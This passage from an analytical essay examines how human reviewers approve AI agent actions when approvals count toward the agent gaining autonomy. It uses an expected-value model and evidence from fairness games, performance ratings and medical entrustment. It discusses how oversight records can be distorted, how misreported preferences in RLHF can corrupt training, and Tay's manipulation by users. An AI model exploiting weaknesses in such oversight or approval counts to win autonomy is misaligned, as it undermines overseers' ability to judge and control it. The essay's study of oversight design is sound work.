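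The author doesn't claim that the standing rules caused people to approve more readily. People with standing rules saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask", so the groups weren't answering quite the same questions. Someone opposed to the assistant reading private messages could forbid it in advance, and their refusal would be missing from the 199 prompts. In either of the other two groups, that person would have seen the prompt and said no. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning the author had not committed to it before collecting the data.

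But missing refusals probably don't explain the whole gap. The rules settled 46 overreaching actions without a prompt, blocking 31 and letting 15 through. If the assistant had asked about all 46 and people had refused every one, the group would still have approved 133 out of 245, or 54 per cent, well above the 40.3 per cent among people who were asked to approve each action.

Something other than rule-setting could still account for the rest. People with standing rules also saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 compared with 18 for people who approved everything. And 19 of the 35 people with standing rules joined in a later round of recruitment, when the study no longer assigned people to groups at random. The main result held among people recruited in the first round, where those with standing rules blocked 25 points less overreach than those who approved each action. But that comparison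 includes only 16 people with standing rules.

The rules people chose may be more informative than the approval gap. People avoided "never" nearly as much as "allow", so they seemed reluctant to settle a question permanently either way. This was partly because the categories were too broad. A rule against spending would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. Breadth can't fully explain the choices about private information, where every action in the simulated day was an overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing useful. Yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", perhaps because they didn't know what requests would come. The author describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it.

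People sometimes approved the kinds of actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Before the simulated day, everyone said how the assistant should handle some example situations. Among the people with standing rules, there were 56 cases in which someone had answered "never" to an example and later faced a prompt for the matching overreach, and they approved 24 of these prompts. They may have had good reasons, or they may have found it easier to say yes to a specific, plausible request, especially as no real money or messages were at stake.

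In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 22.4 per cent of software practitioners said they refuse blanket permission and prefer the agent to ask each time. Some interviewees gave blanket approval but kept certain commands, credentials or sensitive code off limits.

A promotion threshold could bypass this reluctance. The 35 people with standing rules gave lasting permission in only 10 of their 140 rules, but then approved 133 overreaching actions one at a time. If those approvals had counted towards autonomy, the assistant could have gained a freedom that most of these people had declined to grant when asked outright. With a consequence notice, they would know before clicking that their approvals counted towards autonomy, and people this wary of lasting permission might well become stricter.

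## How should a reviewer respond, in theory?

If people dislike granting lasting permission, a consequence notice gives them a reason to reject refunds they would otherwise approve. Whether it is a good reason depends on how much the autonomy matters and how much closer one approval brings it. An expected-value model, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability, makes both factors explicit.

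### Judging the case alone

Take a reviewer who has seen no notice. Let q be the chance, given everything the reviewer has read, that a refund is faulty. Approving a sound refund gains b, approving a faulty one loses c, and rejecting is worth zero either way. (This c is a loss, not the criterion c of signal detection theory.) The expected value of approving is

(1 − q)b − qc

and the reviewer should approve when it is above zero, which means when q is below b/(b + c). Suppose that b = 1 and c = 19, because a faulty refund costs the shop money and may attract more fraud. The cut-off is then 1/20, so the reviewer should approve only if the chance of a fault is under 5 per cent.

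Signal detection theory leads to the same rule by another route. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter, derives the criterion that maximises expected gain. The reviewer asks how much better the evidence fits a faulty refund than a sound one, and rejects when this ratio exceeds a figure called β. For the refunds,

β = (share sound ÷ share faulty) × (b ÷ c)

If 10 refunds in 100 are faulty, β is 9 × 1/19, or 0.47. The reviewer should therefore reject a refund unless the evidence fits a sound refund more than about twice as well as a faulty one. Rare faults raise β and costly faults lower it. Landy notes that both effects apply to baggage screeners, since bombs are very rare and missing one is disastrous.

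On the scale used earlier to compare reviewers, the best criterion is ln(β)/d′. For the careful reviewer, who rejected 8 of 10 faulty refunds and 9 of 90 sound ones, the best criterion is about −0.35, but their actual criterion was 0.2. They are therefore too lenient for these stakes even before they are told that approvals grant autonomy. At the best criterion, they would reject about 9 of the faulty refunds and 22 of the sound ones, and the total value of 100 verdicts would rise from 43 to about 54.

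### Adding the promotion

Now suppose that approving, compared with rejecting, raises the chance of promotion by d, and that promotion is worth V to the reviewer, in the same units as b. V is negative for someone who thinks the agent would do more harm than good on its own. The expected value of approving becomes

(1 − q)b − qc + dV

The table applies this to two refunds. A d of 1/250 means that 250 approvals share the credit for promotion equally, and a d of 1 means that this approval alone decides the promotion.

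| Refund | Value of approving, case alone | V | Value at d = 1/250 | Value at d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks sound (q = 0.02) | 0.60 | −50 | 0.40: approve | −49.4: reject |
| Doubtful (q = 0.10) | −1.0 | +50 | −0.8: reject | 49: approve |

In general, the reviewer should approve when q is below (b + dV)/(b + c). At d = 1/250, the cut-off moves from 5 per cent to 4 per cent for the reviewer who opposes autonomy and to 6 per cent for the one who supports it. Only refunds close to the cut-off get a different verdict. This changes the reviewer's standard for approval without changing how well they distinguish good refunds from bad ones.

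As d grows, the evidence in the case matters less, until it doesn't matter at all. For the opponent, the cut-off falls to zero at d = 0.02, and beyond that they should reject every refund, however sound. For the supporter, it reaches 100 per cent at d = 0.38, and beyond that they should approve every refund, even one they know to be faulty. The opponent reaches this point at a much smaller d because the penalty for wrongly rejecting a refund is 1, compared with 19 for wrongly approving one.

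So the model doesn't predict that a notice makes reviewers in general stricter or laxer. In a team that disagrees about the agent, the overall approval rate might barely change while reviewers disagree more about any given refund.

The right value of V depends on the work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses a simple model to weigh the cost of reviewing an action against the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed, assuming that errors spread more as autonomy grows. When the expected harm is about a third of the review cost, the best arrangement leaves 78 per cent of actions unreviewed. When it is 80 per cent of the review cost, that share falls to 8 per cent, and when it exceeds the review cost, every action should be reviewed. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest that V could be positive for a modest promotion and negative for full autonomy, even for the same agent.

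A reviewer's own V may differ from the organisation's, because promotion could free the reviewer from a tedious queue or eliminate their job. If review was already a formality, which Hsu and colleagues would count as autonomy in practice, V should be close to zero.

### How decisive is one approval?

If promotion depends on a simple count of approvals, d is probably smaller than the screen suggests. Rejecting refund number 250 only delays the promotion by one case, because the next approval will trigger it. For the last approval, d would be near 1 only if something else closed the opportunity, such as a trial ending that day.

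A single verdict can be more likely to be decisive when the rate is measured over a fixed number of cases. Legion Health's system in Utah is allowed at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests, so one verdict changes the result only if the other 249 cases produce exactly four. If each of those cases independently has a 1 per cent chance of a disagreement, the first physician's verdict has about a 13 per cent chance of being decisive, over 30 times the 1/250 in the table. By the last case, d is 1 if there have been exactly four disagreements and zero otherwise.

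A reviewer would therefore need to know the rule and the running total to work out d. With "don't ask again" in Claude Code, d is 1, but the user can choose a plain yes to approve the action without granting permission for later ones.

### When is more checking worthwhile?

So far q has been fixed, but a reviewer can learn more by opening the account history. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* states that information "only has value if it changes the decision". For the refund with q = 0.02, an unchecked approval is worth 0.60. A perfect check would stop the faulty 2 per cent of such refunds and raise the value to 0.98, so the check is worth doing if the time and effort it takes are valued at less than 0.38. If every gain and loss doubled, the check would be worth 0.76, but the approval cut-off would stay at 5 per cent because the ratio of b to c would not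 change.

A consequence notice may not raise the stakes in this way. If the reviewer has already made up their mind about the agent and d is 1, they will reject (or approve) whatever the account history contains. Checking the history is then worth nothing to them, so a notice could give them a reason to stop reading it.

Checking becomes more valuable when the case also bears on whether the agent deserves autonomy. Suppose a decisive refund has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, and the reviewer values promoting the agent at +10 if the refund is sound and −90 if it is faulty. Weighted by probability, these values average to zero, so the reviewer neither favours nor opposes autonomy and, without checking, should still reject the refund. But a perfect check is now worth 9.9, up from 0.9, because it lets the reviewer approve a sound refund and promote an agent they have better reason to trust.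 This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect a notice to make people look harder, and it applies only if the reviewer is unsure about the agent.

People do look harder when accuracy is better rewarded, though perhaps not much harder. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed 52 students screens of 100 balls, of which either 49 or 51 were red, and gave them unlimited time to decide which. Points improved a student's chance of winning $40. Increasing the reward for a correct answer from 5 to 95 points raised accuracy from 67 to 75 per cent. Some students guessed at both reward levels, and others were nearly always right at both.

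Another of their experiments suggests that a reason to look can improve decisions it wasn't meant to affect. It gave 28 students a choice between a sure 50 points and an option that was worth slightly more if 51 balls were red but less if 49 were. With so little to gain, many didn't bother to count, and when 51 were red they chose the better option only 28.3 per cent of the time. The researchers then added a third option, worth 100 points if 49 balls were red and nothing otherwise. This made counting worthwhile, and when 51 were red, students now chose the better option 55.6 per cent of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who opens the account history because of the promotion may catch a fault in the refund.

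Extra effort doesn't always improve performance. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered students in Nairobi bonuses worth more than a month's income for solving reasoning problems. Compared with ordinary laboratory payments, the large bonuses raised response times by about 40 per cent, but performance improved significantly in only one of six tasks. Two of the tasks tested whether people take account of how rare something is, which a reviewer must do to estimate q. A notice may therefore lead reviewers to spend more time reading without detecting many more faults.

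### A verdict on the case or a vote on the system

When dV outweighs everything else in the formula, the reviewer is effectively deciding how much autonomy the agent should have rather than whether the refund is right. *Two Concepts of Rules* (Rawls, 1955) draws a similar distinction in criminal law. A judge looks to the past to settle whether this person broke the law, while a legislator looks to the future to settle which laws would serve society. Consequences that are a good reason for passing a law may be a bad reason for convicting someone under it.

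American courts try to keep jurors from considering the consequences of their verdicts. The Ninth Circuit's *6.22 Jury Consideration of Punishment* (2026), a model instruction from a federal appeals court, tells jurors that they may not consider punishment in deciding whether the government has proved its case. In the US Supreme Court's *Shannon v. United States* (1994), a defendant who pleaded insanity wanted the jury to be told that an insanity verdict would lead to his commitment, arguing that jurors might otherwise think he would walk free. The court held that judges need not give this instruction, partly because it would draw attention to what jurors should ignore. It added that accurate information might lead some jurors to convict to be safe, since the only confinement the law guaranteed was at most 40 days before a hearing.

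There is a good argument that reviewers are in a different position from jurors. A jury can leave punishment to the judge, but when software promotes the refund agent automatically at 250, nobody else decides whether the agent is ready. A reviewer who ignores the promotion may therefore be ignoring the largest effect of approving. In the table, the opponent who approves the sound-looking refund at d = 1 gains 0.60 on the refund but, by their own estimate, loses 50 on the promotion, so declining does not seem irrational.

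The opposing argument is that such verdicts make the record on which the promotion depends unreliable. Rawls imagines an institution of "telishment", under which officials may condemn an innocent person when they believe this serves society. People would no longer know whether someone convicted was guilty. Similarly, a manager who sees 240 approvals couldn't tell how many refunds were sound and how many a sympathetic reviewer had waved through. The approvals would partly reflect the reviewer's existing trust in the software, when they were supposed to show whether that trust was justified. Such verdicts can also harm the customer, who is owed $60 and doesn't get it because of a disagreement about software.

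In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study AI training in which several people's comparisons of outputs shape a model's behaviour. They prove that, under existing methods, people who care about the final model can gain by misreporting their preferences, and that even one such person can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, someone who disagrees with everyone else gains influence by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody in the group cares about. Methods that remove the incentive to misreport can also perform badly. With k people, the result can be k times worse than the best possible one.

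The proof draws on a theorem about elections, but the problem largely disappears when an election has only two outcomes. If reviewers voted directly on whether to promote the agent, a majority vote would give none of them a reason to lie about what they wanted. A scheme that counts verdicts on refunds as votes on promotion would still have the problem, because a reviewer's honest verdict on a refund may differ from their honest vote on promotion.

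Both arguments seem right. The problem is that one click has to answer both whether a refund is sound and whether the AI should be promoted. If someone has authority over the promotion, raising concerns with that person is better than rejecting sound refunds. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats refusing an action that breaks no written rule as a false alarm, and recommends taking the concern to whoever is entitled to decide.

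### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that reviewers weigh each case, but many approvals are closer to a reflex. A user who accepts 93 per cent of prompts out of habit isn't comparing q with 0.05, and adding dV won't change that unless the notice breaks the habit. Fatigue also interferes with reviewers' judgment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poor attention, motivation and training among the reasons overseers can miss signs of a fault.

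Even attentive reviewers may put the cut-off in the wrong place. Landy cites evidence that people are bad at choosing a cut-off when what they are looking for is very rare. The right cut-off also depends on the share of faulty cases in the queue. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes gates that approve low-risk actions automatically and send a person only what the rules don't settle. If such a gate removed 50 sound refunds from the original 100, a fifth of the remaining refunds would be faulty and β would fall from 0.47 to 0.21, so a reviewer who kept the old cut-off would approve too many.

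Most people also dislike giving a verdict they believe is wrong, which the model leaves out. If the reviewer who opposes autonomy counted this as a loss of 5, they would reject the sound-looking refund only once d passed about 0.11, instead of 0.012. A sense of duty may restrain reviewers near a real pass mark more than the formula implies, but their actual behavior would have to be measured.

Finally, reviewers rarely know V or d. Doctronic's physicians in Utah had conflicting public accounts of the threshold and no published pass mark. Reviewers in that position have to guess whether their approval matters at all, and seeing "240 of 250" on a screen encourages them to think the chance is high.

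## Do people choose differently when told their choices will shape an AI?

Under the expected-value model, an AI's future should affect a reviewer's verdict only if the verdict changes that future and the reviewer cares about the outcome. Experiments that tell people their choices will train an AI can test part of this prediction, because researchers can vary who the trained AI will affect.

The best-developed series of studies comes from Washington University in St. Louis and uses the *ultimatum game*. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the split, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30 per cent of the total.

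### Giving up money to teach an AI fairness

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited people online to respond to 24 offers each. Each offer split $10 and gave the responder between $1 and $6. Half the offers came from an AI and half from another participant. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that their responses would train an AI, which they would face in a follow-up session within a few weeks. In every round, this group saw a reminder, a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI". The control group was not told about any training.

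In the first experiment, the 110 people who thought they were training an AI accepted fewer unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the 103 controls, but accepted fair offers about as often. Whether an offer came from the AI or a person made no detectable difference.

These people may have been trying to get better offers for themselves later, since they expected to meet the AI again. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with a third group, whose AI would face only other participants. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the people who expected to meet the AI themselves.

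Treiman and colleagues chart the acceptance rates without giving percentages, but we can estimate the size of each effect from their t statistics. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the difference between the group means is roughly t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations.

| Who would face the trained AI | People training | Controls | Drop in acceptance, unfair offers | Drop in acceptance, fair offers |
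|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant (experiment 1) | 110 | 103 | 0.36 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| The participant (experiment 2) | 127 | 101 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Other people (experiment 2) | 107 | 101 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

If acceptance rates followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 would mean that the average person training the AI accepted fewer unfair offers than about 64 per cent of the controls did. An effect of 0.69 would raise that to about 75 per cent.

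The drop for fair offers in the second experiment came mostly from offers of $4, the lowest the researchers counted as fair. Offers of $5 and $6 were unaffected. The expected-value model also predicts that a small push towards strictness changes only the doubtful cases.

However, the participants gave up very little money. Their bonus was 5 per cent of what they earned in one randomly drawn round. Half of the offers were unfair, and these averaged $2, so someone who rejected every unfair offer lost about 5 cents on average. The researchers acknowledge that larger sums might have changed the result, since other studies find that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake.

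### Strategy or gut reaction?

The effect doesn't seem to shrink when the AI's future matters less to participants, as it should if they were weighing consequences. According to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, the team also told some people that nobody in the study would meet the AI they trained, and the results were "remarkably similar". This also counts against reciprocity, the idea that people train a fair AI for others in the hope that others will do the same for them. Participants could still have imagined that someone outside the study would use the AI.

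*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people made the same shift towards fairness whether or not they could benefit from it. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. When the researchers later invited people back to play and told them that this time their responses would not train an AI, those who had trained one before kept up their changed behaviour.

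The researchers interpret this as habit. People may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices, and those who accepted the invitation may have differed from those who didn't. But if reviewers respond the same way, an operator who removes a consequence notice shouldn't expect their judgments to return to normal immediately.

Kool warned that the team had not asked participants about their motives. He said the mention of training may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". Some of the effect could also have come from feeling watched, because in the 2023 design only the people training an AI saw the webcam.

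A later series of experiments, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), set fairness against self-interest. People trained an AI to respond to offers, and in a follow-up session the AI would respond to proposals made by them or by other participants. Those who expected to make proposals to the AI had a financial reason to accept unfair offers, since this earned money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, in three experiments. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation. The result is stronger evidence against careful pursuit of money than against careful thought, since a person can decide after reflection that fairness is worth a few cents.

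The expected-value model therefore describes these participants poorly. It can account for a preference for fairness by including it in V, the value of the AI's future, but it can't easily explain why the effect lasted once there was no AI to train. A reviewer who reads that approvals grant autonomy might similarly become stricter without working out how much one approval matters.

### When information about others changed nothing

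A German experiment found that people may not change their choices even when they know those choices will affect strangers through an AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2021) paired students at Goethe University Frankfurt to play the *dictator game*, in which one player decides how to divide money and the other has no say. The 161 dictators each made 30 choices between two ways of dividing the money. An algorithm then learned from those choices and made a 31st on the dictator's behalf, for real money.

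All the dictators knew they were training the algorithm. The five groups differed in whom the algorithm would affect and in whether its choices could hurt the dictator. The table covers the choices in which one option was better for the dictator and the other for the receiver.

| Whom the algorithm's choices affected | Dictators | Selfish choices | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator's own pair | 34 | 66.0% | 12.6 s |
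| Also a later pair of strangers | 34 | 68.3% | 12.9 s |
| Also a later pair, with the dictator paid half of what the later dictator got | 30 | 73.0% | 10.5 s |
| As above, but with a 50% chance of being paid half of what the later receiver got | 31 | 48.4% | 15.9 s |
| The dictator's own pair, with a 50% chance that the two swapped payoffs from the algorithm's choice | 32 | 58.2% | 13.7 s |

Telling dictators that the algorithm would also decide for strangers had no detectable effect on their choices or the time they took. But the groups were small, and the published standard errors are consistent with anything from about 10 percentage points fewer selfish choices to about 15 points more.

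Dictators chose less selfishly when the algorithm's later choices could hurt them. Among those with a financial stake in the later pair, 48.4 per cent of choices were selfish when the dictator might receive the later receiver's share, compared with 73.0 per cent without that possibility. Dictators who faced that possibility also took about 50 per cent longer to decide. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that information alone doesn't make people take responsibility for what they teach an AI, and that they must also risk being harmed by it.

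The researchers argue that the dictators were not protecting their own income, because a selfish choice still earned the most on average. Only a tenth of a dictator's expected earnings came from a receiver's payoff. When the swap applied to the dictator's own pair instead, that share rose to a quarter, which should have made self-interested dictators less selfish, but they were more selfish, at 58.2 per cent. However, the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some dictators may also have preferred equal divisions as insurance against ending up with the smaller share.

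This result conflicts with the ultimatum experiments less than it seems to. Treiman and colleagues compared people who knew they were training an AI with people who had heard nothing about it. Klockmann and colleagues had no uninformed group, so any effect of knowing about the training would already be present in their 66.0 per cent. The roles also differ, since a responder who rejects $2 out of $10 is refusing to be treated badly, whereas a dictator gives up money to treat someone else well. Knowing about the training might bring out resentment of a bad offer more easily than generosity to a stranger.

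Refund reviewers are closer to the dictators in one respect, since the shop and its customers bear most of the consequences if the agent makes mistakes on its own. On this evidence, a notice might have little effect on reviewers who will never deal with the agent again, and more on those who will have to sort out its errors.

The decision times also fit the expected-value model's prediction that higher stakes needn't make people look more carefully if they have already made up their minds. Dictators who stood to gain a second time, from the later dictator's payoff, chose about 2.4 seconds faster than those who knew only that strangers would be affected. The extra money gave them another reason to choose what most of them already chose. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and time on a page is only a rough measure of attention.

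### What question does an approval answer?

A notice could also change what reviewers think they are being asked. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people report facts differently when those facts determine whether a rule has been broken. The researchers wrote four simple codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in meals.

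One group of online workers never saw the rule and only marked which of the three features were present in each item. The researchers counted a violation if a worker marked any of them. A second group read the rule, judged whether each item broke it, and marked the features that justified their verdict. Each group labelled 2,000 photos or comments per code, with 20 people judging each item.

The two methods should logically give the same answer, but people who judged the rule directly found fewer violations under all four codes. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, workers who knew the rule were also less likely to say the feature was there. Someone might call a dog large when asked about its size, but not when "large" means it can't live in the building.

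Balagopalan and colleagues checked several other explanations. Workers who saw only the features may have lacked context, so the researchers told another group, for example, that the question was whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome". Their answers still differed from those of workers who judged the rule. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, nor did asking for the facts before the verdict. The gap tended to be larger for contentious items. When at least a fifth of the workers who judged only the facts disagreed with the rest about a meal, the two methods gave significantly different results 63 per cent of the time.

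The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt in close cases because wrongly finding a violation could harm someone, whereas a wrong factual answer only misdescribes the world. In the refund formula, this would mean a larger b, the loss from rejecting a sound refund. If b doubles from 1 to 2 and the loss from a faulty approval stays at 19, the reviewer should approve whenever the chance of a fault is below about 9.5 per cent, instead of 5 per cent. The researchers can't confirm that only the standard moved, because they can't measure discrimination when there is no correct answer to how big a dog must be to count as large.

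The wording of the question was enough to change the verdicts in this experiment, although nobody received a consequence notice and no real dog owner or diner was affected. An "Approve" button doesn't specify the question, so a reviewer might take it to mean that the tracking record shows no delivery, that the refund follows the shop's policy, or that the agent can be trusted with refunds like this one. A notice that approvals lead to autonomy makes the last meaning more likely.

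A reviewer who thinks of the customer will tend to approve a doubtful refund, because a wrong rejection leaves someone $60 out of pocket. A reviewer who thinks that approving means vouching for the agent may instead reject it, because the harm now seems to come from trusting the agent too soon. Raters whose verdict decides a person's future have more reason to be lenient, because a harsh mistake would hurt that person.

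How reviewers interpret the question also affects how their answers can be used. When Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on the purely factual labels, the models found violations more often than people who had judged whether the rule was broken. An operator would make a similar mistake by reading an approval as "this agent is ready" when the reviewer meant only "this parcel didn't arrive".

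### How much carries over to reviewers

In the ultimatum game, people could teach the AI by making the choice they wanted it to copy. The game is a good match for approvals that become training data and a weaker one for a promotion threshold, where a verdict changes how closely people watch the agent but not necessarily how it behaves. A reviewer who rejects a sound refund to keep the count at 239 isn't trying to teach the agent anything. If the same verdicts also trained the agent, that rejection would teach it to refuse refunds to customers who deserve them, which might discourage a wary reviewer from holding the count down.

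Treiman and colleagues also never told participants how the AI would learn from their choices. Participants had to guess whether it would try to be fair or to keep as much money as possible, and the researchers expect that people would behave differently if they knew. A promotion threshold is much more specific, since a reviewer who sees "240 of 250" knows what another approval does to the count. Reviewers may therefore find deliberate steering easier than the participants in these experiments did.

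The participants probably also had similar ideas of a fair split, so their choices shifted in the same direction. People who want different things from an AI will push it in different directions. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. If reviewers disagree about the refund agent, their choices could also shift in different directions and cancel out in the average.

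None of these games required participants to look for a problem, which is the largest gap in the evidence. An offer of $2 out of $10 is visibly unfair, and rejecting it takes no more work than accepting it. A faulty refund may look fine until the reviewer opens the account history, and people who will give up 5 cents for fairness may not be willing to spend five minutes reading a file. The experiments can therefore show people changing their standard or trying to steer an AI, but they can't show whether a notice helps reviewers tell faulty actions from sound ones.

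*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports less encouraging evidence from a task in which people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected the wrong ones. Offering extra pay to the best performers did not meaningfully improve performance. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Participants who viewed AI more favourably left more of its errors uncorrected and were less accurate overall, although more than half of the participants skipped the attitude survey. A bonus for accuracy is a different incentive from a warning about autonomy, but if the pattern holds for refunds, the reviewers most comfortable with promoting the agent would also be the most likely to miss its mistakes.

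## Are evaluators softer or harder when their verdict decides what happens next?

Unlike the participants in those experiments, managers, clinical supervisors and jurors can take away someone's job, medical career or liberty. Researchers have measured how their judgments change when the consequences are greater. These evaluators judge people rather than AI agents, so it matters why their judgments change as well as by how much.

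### Ratings that affect pay

Managers tend to rate their staff more generously when the rating affects pay or promotion. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 studies with a total sample of 57,775. Each study compared ratings made for administrative decisions, such as pay rises or promotions, with ratings made for research or staff development. The administrative ratings averaged 0.25 standard deviations higher (95% interval 0.12 to 0.38), or 0.32 after correcting for the ratings' unreliability.

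Suppose 15 per cent of staff fall below the bar for promotion when managers rate them for research. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the uncorrected difference implies that only about 10 per cent would fall below it when the ratings decide promotions.

Jawahar and Williams estimate that the true effect could range from −0.46 to 1.11 depending on the setting, so some people probably rate more harshly when their ratings have consequences. The table shows where the corrected effect was larger and smaller.

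| Feature of the study | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Field: 0.41 | Laboratory: 0.09 |
| Raters | People working in organisations: 0.50 | Students: 0.22 |
| Direction | Superior rates subordinate: 0.40 | Subordinate rates superior: 0.09 |
| What the rater saw | The person in action: 0.41 | A written description: 0.15; a video: −0.04 |

Managers were therefore most generous to real subordinates, whom they would have to face afterwards. The four comparisons overlap, because practising managers mostly appear in field studies. Some are also based on very few studies (four for written descriptions and two for video). Three studies asked for a decision, such as whether to give a pay rise, instead of a rating. They found almost the same effect, which suggests that a reviewer with only an "Approve" button could be lenient too.

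Managers may inflate ratings to avoid giving bad news, to protect someone's pay or to encourage a weak performer. Jawahar and Williams note that managers also sometimes lower the ratings of rebellious subordinates who perform well. In both cases, the rater chooses the outcome first and then picks a rating to match.

### The same principals rating the same teachers

Raters who give higher scores on average may or may not have become worse at telling good workers from bad ones. *Assessing Principals' Assessments* (Grissom and Loeb, 2017) examined this by comparing school principals' confidential ratings of teachers with their official evaluations of the same teachers. In interviews in spring 2012, 98 principals in Miami-Dade County, Florida, each confidentially rated three or four named teachers from 1 to 6. The official evaluations used a scale from 1 to 4 and could contribute to a teacher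 losing their job.

In the interviews, principals gave 15 per cent of teachers a 3 or lower for their overall work in the classroom. In the official evaluations, only 2.9 per cent of the district's teachers fell below "effective" on any of the seven standards that principals judged. In the interviews, principals gave 13 teachers a 1 or 2 for their work both inside and outside the classroom. Officially, these teachers averaged 3.2, slightly better than "effective".

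The official ratings still contained information about who taught well. Grissom and Loeb compared the official and interview ratings with estimates of how much each teacher raised pupils' test scores. The correlation for reading was 0.22 with either set of ratings, while for maths it was 0.31 with the official ratings and 0.42 with the interview ratings. In signal detection terms, the principals' standard seems to have moved a lot, and their ability to tell stronger teachers from weaker ones much less.

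This finding is less reassuring for a promotion threshold than it sounds, because nearly all the information in the official ratings came from the choice between "effective" and "highly effective". If the district had recorded only whether each teacher was at least effective, almost all of them would have had the same result. A count of approvals has the same weakness, because a refund the reviewer barely accepts counts as much as one they are sure about.

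The gap between 15 and 2.9 per cent also overstates the effect of the stakes. The scales and questions differed, the interviews covered only a selected group of teachers, and a six-point scale may make low scores easier to give. It was also the first year Florida required high-stakes evaluations of all teachers.

Principals were more generous to some teachers than to others. Teachers in their first two years received official ratings about 0.8 standard deviations above what the interviews predicted, perhaps because a bad score could hurt them most. This estimate became less certain once the researchers accounted for differences between schools and principals. Black teachers received lower official ratings than the interviews predicted. The researchers say this may reflect racial bias, but they couldn't determine from their data whether it did.

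A low rating can also cause problems for the principal. Grissom told Education Week (2017) that a principal might reasonably fear that the teacher would leave in anger, or that the school would struggle to find anyone better after a dismissal. Dwayne Young, a retired administrator from Virginia, disagreed that honesty was the problem and said the hard part was assessing something as complex as teaching. Shaked (2018), in *Why Principals Often Give Overly High Ratings on Teacher Evaluations*, interviewed 39 Israeli principals and found a more mundane reason for high ratings, which was that evaluating teachers properly took a lot of time and principals saw little value in it.

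### How much may a trainee do alone?

Medical training is the closest human parallel to earned autonomy, because supervisors' assessments help determine how much a trainee may do unsupervised. Educators divide clinical work into *entrustable professional activities*, such as presenting a patient's case or obtaining informed consent. For each activity, a supervisor uses an *entrustment scale* to record how much supervision the trainee needs.

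Some of these scales rate how much help the trainee needed in the case just finished. Van Enk and ten Cate (2020), in *"Languaging" tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment*, describe one from surgery that runs from "I had to do" to "I did not need to be there". Other scales concern future cases. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance* used one to rate how far the supervisor would trust the student with each skill at "their next patient encounter", from not at all to unsupervised.

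Reviewers judge whether each refund was sound, but a promotion threshold uses the total of those judgments to answer a different question, whether future refunds will be sound.

Van Enk and ten Cate doubt that past ratings can be interpreted without knowing the circumstances. A surgeon may have taken over because the operating room was running late, and a trainee may have managed without a supervisor only because the night was quiet. They also distinguish between letting a trainee do one task now, which sets no precedent, and formally deciding that the trainee may do it from now on. The formal decision carries more risk, both for future patients and for the assessors' own reputations and legal position. They suggest that it "may prompt deeper and more cautious introspection". This is the best reason in the medical literature to expect that telling reviewers the consequences of their verdict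 will make them stricter, but van Enk and ten Cate argue for this effect rather than measure it.

*Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment* provides a small piece of supporting evidence. It examined why supervisors and trainees gave different ratings for the same case. The scale asked what supervision the trainee required "for THIS case overall". Some supervisors considered how the trainee would have handled complications that never arose, which the trainees had not thought to do. The study suggests that supervisors may have been thinking about future cases while trainees thought about the one they had just finished. A refund reviewer who sees "240 of 250" might similarly start considering how the agent would handle a harder refund than the one on the screen.

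### How reliable are entrustment ratings?

A rating is reliable if it depends mostly on the trainee and would be much the same with another supervisor or patient. In practice, a trainee's record mixes many people's standards. *Implementation of Core Entrustable Professional Activities in the Internal Medicine Clerkship* covered 398 medical students in Minnesota, who each received about 25 ratings from a pool of 825 assessors. One assessor gave 438 ratings and others gave only one.

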